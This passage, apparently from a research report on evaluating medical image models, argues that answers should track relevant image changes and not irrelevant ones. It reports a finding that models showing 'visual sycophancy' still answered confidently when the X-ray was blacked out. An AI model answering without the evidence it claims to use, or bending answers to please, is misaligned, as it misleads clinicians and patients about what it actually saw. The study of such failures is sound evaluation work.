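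Finally, the report should *change when the relevant input changes*. The answer should change if the evaluator replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with one that shows disease, but not if the evaluator only erases a scanner's mark. Checking that the answer changes when the picture is removed is not enough. In 79 per cent of the visual-sycophancy replies on which Hong and Quan's two readers agreed, the model's answer to the real picture had changed or disappeared when the picture was black, but the model had still not declined to answer.
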